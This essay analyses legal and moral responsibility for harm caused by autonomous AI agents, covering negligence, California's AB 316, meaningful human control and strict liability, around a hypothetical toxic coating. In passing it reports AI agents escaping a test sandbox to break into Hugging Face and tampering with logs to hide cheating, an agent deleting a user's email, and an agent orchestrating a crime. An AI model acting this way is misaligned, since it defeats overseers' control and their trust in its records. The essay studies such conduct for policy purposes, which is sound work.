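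Kiener concludes that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, its engineers, testers and users may all meet this condition. He therefore thinks AI produces too many answerable people instead of too few. His argument deals fairly well with the worry that no one will have to explain a harm, but it doesn't show that anyone deserves blame or owes compensation.

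### How negligence reaches an operator

Courts can often decide who pays for an injury without settling what the AI system "wanted" or how it reached its result. In a negligence case, the injured person generally has to show that the defendant had a duty to take care, fell short of what a reasonable person would have done, and thereby caused an injury of a kind the defendant could have foreseen.

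In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care or skill in managing their property, as the California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025) explains. This basic rule is typical. An AI agent is property, and a firm that lets one design chemicals without review is probably not managing it with ordinary care.

Other parts of the law depend on a state of mind, which makes them harder to apply to AI. In the United States, for example, public figures who sue for defamation have to show that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility. Suppose a chatbot invents crimes and attributes them to a politician. The chatbot doesn't know anything in the required sense, and the company that runs it has never seen the accusations.

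Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, propose two ways for the law to deal with AI programs' lack of intentions. Courts could presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions, or they could ignore intentions and ask whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already sets a stricter standard for humans, the same standard would apply to AI.

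They justify this by arguing that the law requires proof of a guilty mind mainly to protect human freedom. If courts punished honest mistakes, people would be afraid to speak. A program has no freedom to protect and can't be frightened into silence. The argument is a little hasty, though, because the companies behind the program can be frightened, and might withdraw a useful product to avoid lawsuits.

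Ayres and Balkin describe three ways the law can hold a human liable. People can be liable for what an AI program does on their behalf, much as employers are for their employees. They can also be liable for training or supervising it carelessly, or for offering it to others when a reasonable person would know that it may cause harm. Ayres and Balkin argue that, in general, nobody should owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a human with an AI agent. If the coating firm would have been liable for a reckless human chemist, it should be liable for the agent.

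This is partly a proposal to change the law, so it offers stronger support for the idea that old legal principles can handle AI than for the idea that current law already does.

### California's ban on blaming the AI

California has written part of this view into law. AB 316 applies to lawsuits against anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. Under California Civil Code section 1714.46, the defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The governor signed the bill in October 2025, according to the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), and it took effect on January 1, 2026.

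The Senate committee found no case in which this defence had succeeded, but it found an attempt. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline refused to pay and called the chatbot a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". A tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02.

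AB 316 leaves defendants with most of their other arguments. They can still argue that the AI didn't cause the injury, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person or company was partly at fault. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, an industry group, had feared that the bill would stop defendants from presenting any evidence about the AI system. Legislators amended the text in September 2025 to clarify that these arguments remain available. Baker Botts, a law firm, calls the ban "narrow but targeted".

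In the coating case, the ban clearly covers the operator and the developer, but it may oddly leave out the second firm, which only sold the coating and may never have used AI. Blaming the agent probably wouldn't help the seller much anyway, because it would still have to explain why it hadn't tested the product.

### A German ruling and an American policy

In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries it shows above search results. Google had argued that users can check the answers and generally know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected both arguments and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities", as the security expert Bruce Schneier reports in *AI and Liability* (2026).

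Schneier agrees with the ruling and thinks the law should treat an AI agent as the legal agent of whoever deploys it. If a company's human writers made the same mistakes, the company would be liable. Excusing the company because it used AI would give businesses a reason to replace people with AI to escape liability.

He admits the ruling could devastate the product. Tests earlier in the year found mistakes in about 10% of the summaries, and Google handles more than five trillion searches a year. By his calculation, that is 16,000 faulty summaries every second, assuming every search produces a summary. Most of the errors are harmless, but even a tiny harmful share would lead to many lawsuits.

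The Google and Air Canada cases are easy for this view because each company ran the AI itself and presented its words to the public. Google was both developer and operator, so the ruling in its case doesn't help divide responsibility between a developer and a separate operator.

The Trump administration also favors relying on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, prefer existing liability law to new rules. People who agree that existing law is enough may still disagree about whom it should hold responsible. Bessent's remark puts the burden on developers, whereas in the handbook chapter the most obvious culprit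 is the user.

Lawsuits also require victims to know whom to sue. Neither Hugging Face nor the Philadelphia police knew at first whose model was involved. The administration seems to recognise this problem. On October 9, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents involving their models and repair any harm. Relying on lawsuits probably can't work without some such duty to report.

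### Whom people blame

Ordinary people's intuitions matter here, partly because courts often rely on common sense to decide what caused an injury. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on these intuitions with British and American participants. The first experiment had 50 participants, and the others had about 160 each.

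Participants read a story about a man named Henry Brown, who asks a widely used AI system to "generate money quickly". The system decides on its own to hack hundreds of bank accounts. In another version, Brown explicitly orders the hacking. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the losses, and answered similar questions about blame and foreseeability.

In the fourth experiment, Carro and Lagnado added a careless developer. In the version where Brown ordered the hacking, the developer had found in tests that the system could help attack banks but released it anyway. In the version where Brown asked only for money, the developer had failed to test the system properly. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses.

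| Story | User | AI system | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the hacking | 82 | 62 | Not mentioned |
| User asks only for money | 51 | 80 | Not mentioned |
| User orders the hacking, developer ignores test results | 86 | 54 | 78 |
| User asks only for money, developer fails to test properly | 38 | 73 | 82 |

When the AI chose the method, participants held it more responsible than the user. Mentioning the developer lowered the user's rating further, from 51 to 38, even though that version of the story also said the user had gone grocery shopping and left the system unsupervised. The AI's rating hardly changed. The developer scored slightly higher than the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant.

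Another experiment reversed the roles, and the AI asked Brown to make money quickly. He chose to hack the banks and received an average blame rating of 94, compared with 74 for the AI when it had made the same choice. In the last experiment, Carro and Lagnado described the AI as two components, a language model that planned the attack and a tool that carried it out. The user's causal rating then fell to 25, about half its earlier level.

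Carro and Lagnado think their results count against the responsibility gap, because people still hold humans responsible even when an AI system plays the main role. This is true of the developer, but Matthias asked whether such blame is fair, which a survey can't settle.

The results are also awkward for the no-gap view. Brown gave much the same kind of instruction as the coating firm gave its agent, and he received the lowest rating in the story. A jury with these intuitions might put much of the blame on the agent, which can't pay damages. This is a good reason for a law like AB 316, which stops defendants from encouraging a jury to blame the agent.

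The experiments used only one story about theft, in which the user was a private individual. People might judge a company that had injured workers much more harshly. Carro and Lagnado also didn't include a developer who had taken proper care, the case where a gap is most likely.

### Crimes that nobody intended

This view is harder to defend in criminal law. The main US hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an AI agent breaks into a computer on its own. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, who teaches law at the University of Houston and warns that an agent might do something that would be criminal if a person did it, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

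Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, shows how this could happen even with a physical crime. A user gives an agent a lawful goal and access to a credit card. The agent plans a crime and hires people through an online labour platform to carry out parts of it, without telling them what the work is for. The user didn't want a crime, the workers don't know about one, and an AI system can't legally have a guilty mind. Normally, when someone unknowingly helps with a crime, the guilty person is whoever set them to work, but here that is the agent.

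AI agents can already hire people through a website called RentAHuman, which lets them pay for errands. One agent used it to request that a cold Pepsi be brought to its user at a door in Barcelona.

Defenders of existing law can reply that a company doesn't need to prove a crime to sue for negligence after a break-in. It can argue that the developer contained its models carelessly. So Weil's warning is too strong if it covers every such case. It remains plausible where everyone took reasonable care, or where only a criminal penalty fits.

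Most writers who take the problem seriously want to change the law. Krook would make users strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge and make it an offence to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. He would also create strict liability offences for developers whose systems harm the public. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) suggest that courts could use a list of factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional for particular legal purposes, without making the AI a legal person.

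In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed making developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Another draft bill would apply even to developers who took reasonable care. These proposals suggest that many people doubt current law is enough, at least for agents that break into computers.

### Harm that nobody could foresee

Negligence claims also have a weak point, because defendants generally aren't liable for harm they couldn't have foreseen. AB 316 expressly preserves this defense. A developer could say that no reasonable person would have thought of the way its system reached the harmful result, and this will often be true when the system is designed to find things nobody has thought of.

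*Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on US negligence law, argues that excusing developers because they could not foresee how a harm would come about would misplace responsibility. Courts usually ask whether the general kind of harm was foreseeable, so an unusual chain of events is not necessarily a defence. A firm that does not examine a chemical product can foresee that it might poison someone, even if the firm has never heard of the toxic ingredient.

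This reply works best when the harm is familiar and only the way it came about is new. It works less well when the harm is new, such as an illness that no chemical had caused before, and it doesn't help when the defendant foresaw the risk and did everything reasonable to reduce it. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care can't remove the risk that AI agents pose to other people.

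### Who answers in the coating case

The answer depends largely on whether a competent chemist would have spotted the danger in the formula, which the example left open.

If so, the operator faces a serious risk of liability. It released a chemical product without a review that would have prevented the injuries, and it can't blame the agent in a California court. It can try to shift part of the cost to the seller, which also had a chance to test the coating. The developer would probably escape liability unless the workers could show that it had been careless too, for example by hiding its model's known tendency to overlook toxicity. The contract laboratory probably would as well, unless its own tests had revealed the problem.

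Now suppose that no chemist would have seen the danger and no test a reasonable firm would run could have revealed it. The operator was just as careless, but the workers would have been hurt even if it had paid for a review, so a negligence claim against it would probably fail for lack of causation. The seller could make the same argument about its own failure to test.

Philosophers who hold this view could still call the operator responsible, since it knowingly risked making something toxic. But the workers would get nothing from a negligence claim and would have to rely on other rules, such as those on defective products. On Kiener's account, the operator would also owe them an explanation, although nobody at the firm had read the design.

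## The view that a human must stay in control of the work

People who hold this view want at least one informed person to be able to step in while the work is going on. They think a firm that waits until after an accident to ask who was responsible will owe an explanation it can't give. They argue that blame and apologies are hollow if nobody could have known what the system was doing or stopped it.

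### Why finding someone afterwards is not enough

Suppose two firms run identical agents with equally little supervision. One agent designs a harmless varnish, and the other designs a coating that damages people's lungs. Only the second firm could be liable for negligence, because nobody has grounds to sue over a harmless varnish. A duty to stay in control would apply to both firms before anyone got hurt.

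Control also makes responsibility fairer to the person who bears it. *Benefits and Risks of Using AI Agents in Research* (Hosseini, Murad and Resnik, 2026), an essay in the bioethics journal *Hastings Center Report*, compares researchers who rely too much on AI agents to drivers who crash a Tesla while using its driving assistance. The machine can't be held responsible for the mistake, but a researcher who lacked training, didn't know the system's limits or couldn't understand its results wouldn't be fully responsible either. Putting a person's name on the work therefore doesn't close the responsibility gap unless that person can check the work.

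The rules on research misconduct have a similar weakness. They distinguish fabrication from honest mistakes by whether a scientist acted knowingly, intentionally or recklessly. Resnik, Hosseini and Hauswald (2026), in *Autonomous artificial intelligence, scientific research, and human values*, point out that none of these terms fits an AI system, so a university could treat all of an agent's errors as honest mistakes, even data it made up. If a person had been following the work, the university could at least ask what that person knew.

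Hosseini and colleagues want scientists to decide which tasks they should never fully automate. Their candidates include decisions about funding and publication, and some of the entry-level experiments that students learn from. They also suggest that research teams appoint an "AI guarantor" to take responsibility for the integrity of AI-assisted work. In the coating case, the guarantor would be a chemist who had to accept responsibility for the formula before anyone sold it.

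They admit that finding and fixing an agent's mistakes may sometimes take more effort than doing the work another way. Guarantors also need skills that people tend to lose once machines do the routine work. A firm that hands all its chemistry to agents may have no employee with the skills to be a guarantor in ten years.

### The case against fully autonomous agents

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, arguing that nobody should build the most autonomous agents. All four authors worked at Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into in 2026.

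They sort AI systems into five levels by how much of a program the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At the second, the model chooses between paths that a programmer has written, and at the third it also chooses which tool to use and how. At the fourth, it decides which steps to take and when to stop. At the fifth, a fully autonomous agent writes and runs new code.

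The last step matters because, up to the fourth level, developers control which code the agent can use. They can stop it from contacting outsiders by giving it no way to do so, but an agent that writes its own code might create one.

Mitchell and colleagues reached their conclusion by collecting claims about agents from product descriptions, industry surveys, news reports and research, and comparing the benefits and risks for values such as accuracy, privacy and safety. More autonomy increased some benefits, including how much help an agent can give, but it also increased the risks to safety, security and privacy. They found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and many foreseeable harms.

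Their historical example is a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations. People then checked the report against other warning systems and found it was wrong.

That example is a good reason to keep people in charge of launching nuclear weapons, but it provides little evidence about decisions with lower stakes. The rest of the evidence consists of carefully sorted arguments, without measurements of how often agents at each level cause harm. Agents that write and run code are now ordinary tools, so a ban on everything at the fifth level would cover a lot of useful software.

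Mitchell and colleagues' fuller definition is narrower, though, and covers systems that can write and run code "beyond predefined constraints". The Hugging Face break-in supports their worry about such systems, because OpenAI's models got past the isolated test environment that OpenAI had set as a constraint.

The five levels don't capture the danger in the coating case, which is that nobody looks at the result. An agent could work entirely with tools that engineers had written for searching chemistry papers, ordering a laboratory test and sending a formula to a buyer. It would count as only partly autonomous because it never writes code, but it could still design the harmful coating.

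### Tracking and tracing

The idea of meaningful human control comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. Most critics of these weapons wanted to keep a human "in the loop". But merely involving a person doesn't guarantee much if the machine works far faster than people can follow, as *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* explains. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) therefore sets out two conditions for control to be meaningful, tracking and tracing.

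A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons, meaning that it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* describes tracking as a match between what the system does and what its controllers have reason to want. This is more abstract than engineers' usual idea of control as a direct causal link, such as a steering wheel.

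A system can track some reasons and miss others. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that brakes for every pedestrian and merges perfectly but ignores its owner's larger plan to get home safely rather than quickly.

The coating agent tracked the firm's wish for something saleable. The firm could have tested whether it also tracked the workers' health by giving it a choice between two formulas that would sell equally well, one of which damages the lungs. If the agent had no preference, it was not tracking their health. The firm never ran such a test, so it had no way of knowing whether the agent had learned in training to avoid poisons.

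Baum and colleagues follow the philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp, who argues that the system must respond to the reasons that ought to count, whether or not its owner cares about them. An agent that did exactly what its owner wanted would still fail if the owner cared only about money.

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and be in a position to take moral responsibility for it.

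Nobody in the coating case fits that description. The developer's engineers may know that their model overlooks toxicity, but they have never heard of the coating. The operator's managers know about the coating, but perhaps not about the model's weakness. Together they know enough, but no one person does. The operator could have closed this gap fairly cheaply by having a chemist read the developer's documentation and giving her the authority to block the sale.

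A firm can meet one condition without the other. If an agent reliably avoided toxic formulas but nobody understood how it worked, the firm would meet only the tracking condition, and nobody could answer for the agent's first failure. If a chemist knew that the agent ignored toxicity and approved its formula anyway, the firm would meet only the tracing condition, and the chemist would plainly be to blame.

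Meeting both conditions doesn't guarantee safety. If no chemist could have recognised the danger, the firm might still have sold the harmful coating, even with a health-conscious agent and a well-informed supervisor.

### Six forms of supervision

*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes an automated laboratory's autonomy in terms of who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who carries out the physical work and recovers from faults, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. A laboratory might let software choose the next experiment but have an expert judge the evidence, so a firm can have a good deal of control at one stage and none at another.

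A law or a company policy could require people to take part at six points.

| Form of supervision | Who does it | What they must know | What it would catch in the coating case | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the problem | Operator | Which kinds of product are dangerous | The agent's move into industrial chemicals | Little time, but the firm may miss unexpected opportunities |
| Approving the plan | Operator | Enough chemistry to notice a missing step | A plan without toxicity tests | A few hours, and more whenever the plan changes |
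| Approving risky actions | Operator, using a pause that the developer or system builder provides | Which actions are dangerous or hard to undo | An order for a hazardous ingredient, or an offer to a buyer | Delays, and a temptation to approve without reading |
| Watching, with power to stop | Operator, with the developer watching for misuse of its model | What normal work looks like, and how to stop it safely | Strange orders or runaway spending, but probably not a toxic formula | Staff on duty whenever the agent runs |
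| Reviewing before release | Operator, preferably with an outside expert | Toxicology, and how workers will apply the coating | The danger in the formula, if a competent chemist could see it | Days or weeks for each product, plus tests |
| Monitoring afterwards | Operator and seller, with the developer looking for faults that recur across customers | Who uses the coating, and the first symptoms of harm | Illnesses that no earlier check revealed | Years of record-keeping, and some people are already ill |

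Review before release would probably have done the most good in the coating case. Approving the plan might have done the most good for the time spent, because a reviewer needs only a few hours to notice that nobody has scheduled a toxicity test. If no chemist could have recognised the danger, only monitoring would have helped much, by limiting the number of people who fell ill.

The order would be different for the Hugging Face break-in. A review of the finished results would have come too late, but someone who was watching the test and could stop it might have cut the attack short. A law requiring the same form of supervision for every AI system would therefore waste a lot of effort.

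Most of these forms need experts, who are scarce. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) predicts that liability for AI research will fit mostly within current practice, but that more AI-generated research will require more human experts. Some of the human work is easy to overlook, because a laboratory that reports only how long its robots ran unattended leaves out the people who built the equipment, wrote the procedures and confirmed the results. All six forms also rely on people noticing what is in front of them, which they often fail to do.

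King proposes a responsibility map, on which the coating firm might name a research director to approve each class of experiment, a safety officer to suspend the agent and a chemist to verify the formula. King thinks the map must become clearer as a system becomes more autonomous and its actions harder to reverse.

He also warns that a nominal approver at the end of an automated process creates only an illusion of accountability. Supervisors need enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. If the chemist receives 300 formulas every Friday afternoon and can't delay a sale, naming her on the map does very little to ensure accountability.

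Some controls should work even when no one is paying attention. King wants emergency stops that are independent of the AI system, and physical safety locks that even the most capable AI planner can't override.

### Europe's rule and Singapore's guidance

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act makes part of this view law for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Baum and colleagues explain that the people overseeing such a system must be able to understand its "relevant capacities and limitations", monitor it and interpret its output. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output and stop the system safely. The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting where people use it.

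Under the Act, the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market or into service, must design it so that people can oversee it. Article 26 requires the deployer, which uses the system, to assign that oversight to people with the necessary skills. This roughly matches the division between developer and operator, but a firm that builds its own agent on another company's model might count as both the agent's provider and its deployer.

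Article 14 doesn't yet bind anyone. The EU amended the Act in 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, the rules will apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses the Act lists, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendment mostly provided more time.

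Many research systems will probably never fall under Article 14, because the Act as published in 2024 exempts AI systems developed and used solely for scientific research and development. The exemption would normally cover a university's discovery agent, but probably not an agent instructed to find something saleable.

The coating agent would probably fall outside Article 14 for another reason. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers areas such as hiring, education, credit and policing, but not the design of industrial chemicals. Unless the agent was part of the safety equipment in a regulated product, Article 14 wouldn't require anyone to read its formula, even after August 2028.

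Singapore's guidance is weaker but covers more. In January 2026, the government released a framework specifically for AI agents (Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). According to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), the guidance is for all organisations that deploy agents in Singapore, so it would include a coating firm there.

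Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit the risks beforehand, make humans "meaningfully accountable", put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. The framework also notes that supervision can weaken over time. Fintech News Singapore reports that the regulator behind it warned of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system too much because it has worked well before.

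The law firm CMS describes the framework as a best-practice guide in *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* (2026). Ignoring the framework wouldn't in itself break the law, but a court might consider it when deciding what a careful company would have done.

### Setting the terms beforehand

Approving each action and checking the results at the end can both fail with an agent that takes thousands of small steps. Baum and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It has a sensible reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so by the end of the week most of the people it has turned away are students, which the leader would never have wanted. If she approved every reply herself, the agent would save her no time. If she looked only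 at overall patterns, she might not notice the problem until the students had missed their supervision.

Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, the person in charge writes a "normative agenda" that sets the terms on which it may act. The agent works within those terms. Afterwards she inspects what it did, revises the agenda and runs the agent again.

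An agenda contains the agent's purposes, the limits on its actions, the considerations it should weigh when the rules don't settle a case, and when it must hand a decision to a person. For the coating agent, the purpose might be to develop a durable coating that workers can spray safely. The limits might exclude certain ingredients and any contact with buyers. One consideration might be that workers' health matters more than drying time.

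The agent might also have to consult a chemist whenever a formula included a compound with no published safety data. That rule could help even with a danger that no chemist would recognise, because the agent would only have to notice that the data are missing.

The agent that lost its owner's instruction and deleted her email showed that written terms aren't enough by themselves. Baum and colleagues want training and technical barriers to hold an agent to its agenda. The person in charge must be able to express the agenda as reasons, check the agent's record against it, and change the agenda quickly enough to affect the next run.

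This proposal also assigns responsibility for each kind of failure. If the person in charge wrote a careless agenda or never inspected the record, she is at fault. If she did her part but the system didn't follow the agenda, the provider must answer for it. If everyone did their part and harm still occurred, the person in charge owes the victims an explanation but doesn't deserve blame.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that an organisation could write impressive agendas and inspection reports without controlling anything. They limit their account to a single person supervising one or more agents, and say that extending it to an institution would need further work. The coating firm is an institution, so it would first have to put a particular person in charge.

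A more serious problem is that the agenda improves mainly through experience. A research leader can apologise to her students and change the rules, but the coating firm might discover the gap in its agenda only when workers start coughing. This method is much safer when people can undo the first mistake.

Baum and colleagues concede that current agents don't seem to meet their requirements, citing the failures in *Agents of Chaos*. They conclude that operators should postpone high-risk uses until agents meet them. This demanding conclusion rests on a philosophical argument that nobody has yet tested in a working organisation.

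### Matching supervision to what cannot be undone

The main objection to human control is that it removes the benefit of autonomy, as it would with Matthias's cancer-diagnosis program or an open-ended search.

King agrees that requiring approval for every action may slow science without making it more reliable. He would vary supervision according to the system's record, the uncertainty, the consequences of a mistake and whether people could reverse it. *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), a research roadmap, recommends much the same approach and adds that agents should get more freedom only as auditable evidence of their reliability builds up.

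A rough calculation shows how much work this can save. Suppose the coating agent simulates 10,000 formulas, makes 200 of them in the laboratory and proposes five for sale, and a chemist needs two days to review each formula. Reviewing all 10,000 would take 20,000 working days, or nearly 90 years, while reviewing only the final five would take two weeks.

The agent could explore freely in simulation, because a bad formula there harms no one and can be deleted. In the laboratory, it could make small samples from an approved list of ingredients, behind physical safety locks. A chemist would have to authorise any hazardous reaction. The full review would come before the sale, which is the step that matters most, because recalling the coating wouldn't undo damage to people's lungs.

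This answers most of the objection, but it depends on knowing which actions are irreversible. Nobody can make stolen information secret again, for example. Access to the internet, money and other people's computers therefore needs limits from the start, even when the task looks harmless. Small steps can also add up to something permanent, as the students' missed meetings did.

Reliability in one kind of work also doesn't guarantee reliability in another. King notes that analysing scientific papers well doesn't show that an agent can run a chemical laboratory.

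A harder objection is that humans may eventually have worse judgment than the AI. King points to chess, where teams of a person and a program once did well. He argues that as the programs got stronger, the human contribution could become neutral or even harmful. If AI systems become better than chemists at predicting toxicity, a chemist who overrules one may make a product more dangerous.

Heidari and Mohseni (2026) address this objection in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*. They assume that AI is already more accurate than human researchers, but still want accountable people to decide which questions matter and what the findings mean. They argue that even if an AI could predict an election with certainty, announcing its prediction wouldn't replace the vote. They add that people need a way to confirm that an AI is reliable without depending on the AI itself.

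They accept that taking time to understand results that already work slows the search for new ones, and that speed may matter more in an extreme emergency. They would also let society use treatments that work before anyone fully understands them, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century.

Under their argument, people have a smaller job in the coating case than the chess problem might suggest. The firm could measure toxicity with whichever method is most accurate, human or machine. A person should still decide how much risk to the workers is acceptable, and make sure someone has tested the method on chemicals whose effects are known.

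### Who answers in the coating case

On this view, the operator bears primary responsibility. It was at fault from the day it switched on the agent without assigning anyone to check the results. Within the firm, the managers who chose that arrangement are the most responsible. They would still bear most of the responsibility if they had appointed a chemist to check the results but had not given her the time to do it or the power to stop a sale.

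The developer is answerable if it made control impossible or misleading, for example by selling the operator an approval feature that didn't work. Baum and colleagues don't think this would make the operator less answerable, because two parties can each be fully answerable for the same harm. The seller is answerable for its own failure to review the coating.

If no chemist could have recognised the danger, an operator that had supervised the work properly would owe the workers an honest account but wouldn't deserve blame. The actual operator is still at fault because it supervised nothing. Baum and colleagues treat compensation, including the workers' medical bills, as a separate question from blame.

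## The view that developers should pay for harm even without fault

The injured workers in the coating case have medical bills whether or not anyone deserves blame. On the third view, they shouldn't have to prove carelessness to get compensation. A company that blasts rock usually has to pay for damage to its neighbours' houses, even if it worked carefully. People who hold this view want a similar rule for companies that build powerful AI systems.

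Strict liability takes two main forms. For abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting, victims have to prove only that the activity caused their injury. For products, they also have to prove that the product was defective, but the manufacturer is then liable even if it took care. American courts often call a design defective only if a reasonable alternative would have been safer, so a product claim can closely resemble a negligence claim.

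### What victims can't see

Developers hold most of the evidence that could show they were careless. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, makes this its main argument for strict liability in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026): "Victims can't prove what they can't see." Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues similarly complain in *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures, testing and governance.

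The Hugging Face break-in shows how hard it could be to prove fault. Chris Painter, president of the AI evaluator METR, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in its test and that roughly 700 took part in the break-in. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that the agents spent days trying to hide that they had cheated, sometimes by interfering with logs. Anyone who sues over such an incident may depend on records that the developer controls and that its agents have tried to alter.

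The institute exaggerates when it calls the burden of proof "impossible", because courts can order companies to hand over documents. But a worker suing over a modest medical bill probably can't afford experts to read them.

The other main argument is about fairness. The coating firm and the developer profit from a product that puts workers' lungs at risk. If they don't compensate the workers who are injured, those workers are in effect subsidising the product.

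Strict liability makes a victim's case easier, but the workers would still have to show that the coating made them ill. To sue the developer, they would also have to connect its model to the formula.

### What the coating firm would choose

Some invented numbers show how liability could affect the firm's decision to review the coating. Suppose an unreviewed coating has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of harm, and a review that costs $200,000 would remove the risk. The expected harm is the probability times the damage:

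0.01 × $50,000,000 = $500,000

The review costs less than half of that, so it is worthwhile for society as a whole. But a firm that cares only about money compares the cost of the review with what it expects to pay itself. If the workers could prove negligence only 30% of the time, that would be

0.3 × $500,000 = $150,000

The firm saves $50,000 by skipping the review. Under strict liability, it would expect to pay the full $500,000, so it would pay for the review instead.

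This works only if the firm has $50 million to lose. If it has $10 million, bankruptcy limits its loss, and it expects to pay only

0.01 × $10,000,000 = $100,000

The firm skips the review again. Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof". With these numbers, any firm with less than $20 million would do the same. The problem could be common in autonomous invention, because agents let a few people design products that once required a large company with substantial assets.

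| Rule | What the firm expects to pay without a review | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, proved 30% of the time | $150,000 | Skip the review |
| Strict liability, firm can pay in full | $500,000 | Review |
| Strict liability, firm has $10 million | $100,000 | Skip the review |
| Strict liability, with insurance for the full $50 million | $500,000, as a premium | Review, if the insurer can check |

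A negligence rule could also change the firm's decision. If victims could prove negligence more than 40% of the time, a firm with enough assets would expect to pay over $200,000 and would choose the review. A law that gave victims better access to evidence might raise their success rate to that level.

But easier proof wouldn't help if no review could have found the danger, because then the firm's carelessness made no difference. Strict liability might still persuade the firm not to sell the coating, even though it couldn't help the firm find the danger. If the firm expected to make $400,000 in profit before paying $500,000 in compensation, it would do better to abandon the product. Under negligence, it would keep the profit and the workers would bear the loss.

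### What compulsory insurance would change

A government could require the firm to insure itself for $50 million before it runs the agent. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the premium for an unreviewed coating would be $500,000, and a review would reduce it to almost nothing. Even the firm with $10 million would then save about $300,000 by paying for the review, and the workers could collect from the insurer if the firm went bankrupt.

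This depends on the insurer being able to find out whether the firm did the review. If it can't, it has to charge careful and careless firms the same premium. Suppose half of all such firms review their coatings, so that the average expected harm is $250,000. Each firm pays a $250,000 premium whether or not it does a review, so a review only adds $200,000 to its costs. The insurance would still pay the workers, but it would give no firm a reason to make its coating safer.

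The amount of cover matters too. If the law required only $5 million, the small firm would pay a $50,000 premium. It would still risk its own $10 million on the rest of the harm, an expected loss of $100,000. The total of $150,000 is less than the cost of the review.

Insurers seem wary of covering harm from AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude claims related to AI. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. But the specialist firm Armilla began selling cover for AI failures in 2025, backed by underwriters at the Lloyd's of London insurance market. We cannot infer from this how many businesses are now uninsured, because an insurer may ask to use an exclusion and never add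 it to most of its policies.

One reason for caution is that many losses could come from the same flaw. Factory fires usually happen independently, so an insurer can cover thousands of factories and expect only a few to burn in a given year. If thousands of firms use a model that fails to detect toxicity, they may all need money for compensation at once.

### Harm too large for any company to pay

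The largest developers have the same problem as the firm with $10 million. A company worth $1 trillion can't pay for $10 trillion of harm, so even strict liability would give it too little reason to prevent such a disaster.

Gabriel Weil, who warned that agents might commit acts nobody could be convicted of, proposed an answer in a 2024 paper on tort law and catastrophic AI risk. He wants courts to treat training and deploying advanced AI systems as abnormally dangerous, and governments to require insurance. He would also let courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation, even if nobody acted maliciously or recklessly. If a weakness caused an accident small enough for the company to afford, these damages would make it pay for the catastrophe it had risked through the same weakness.

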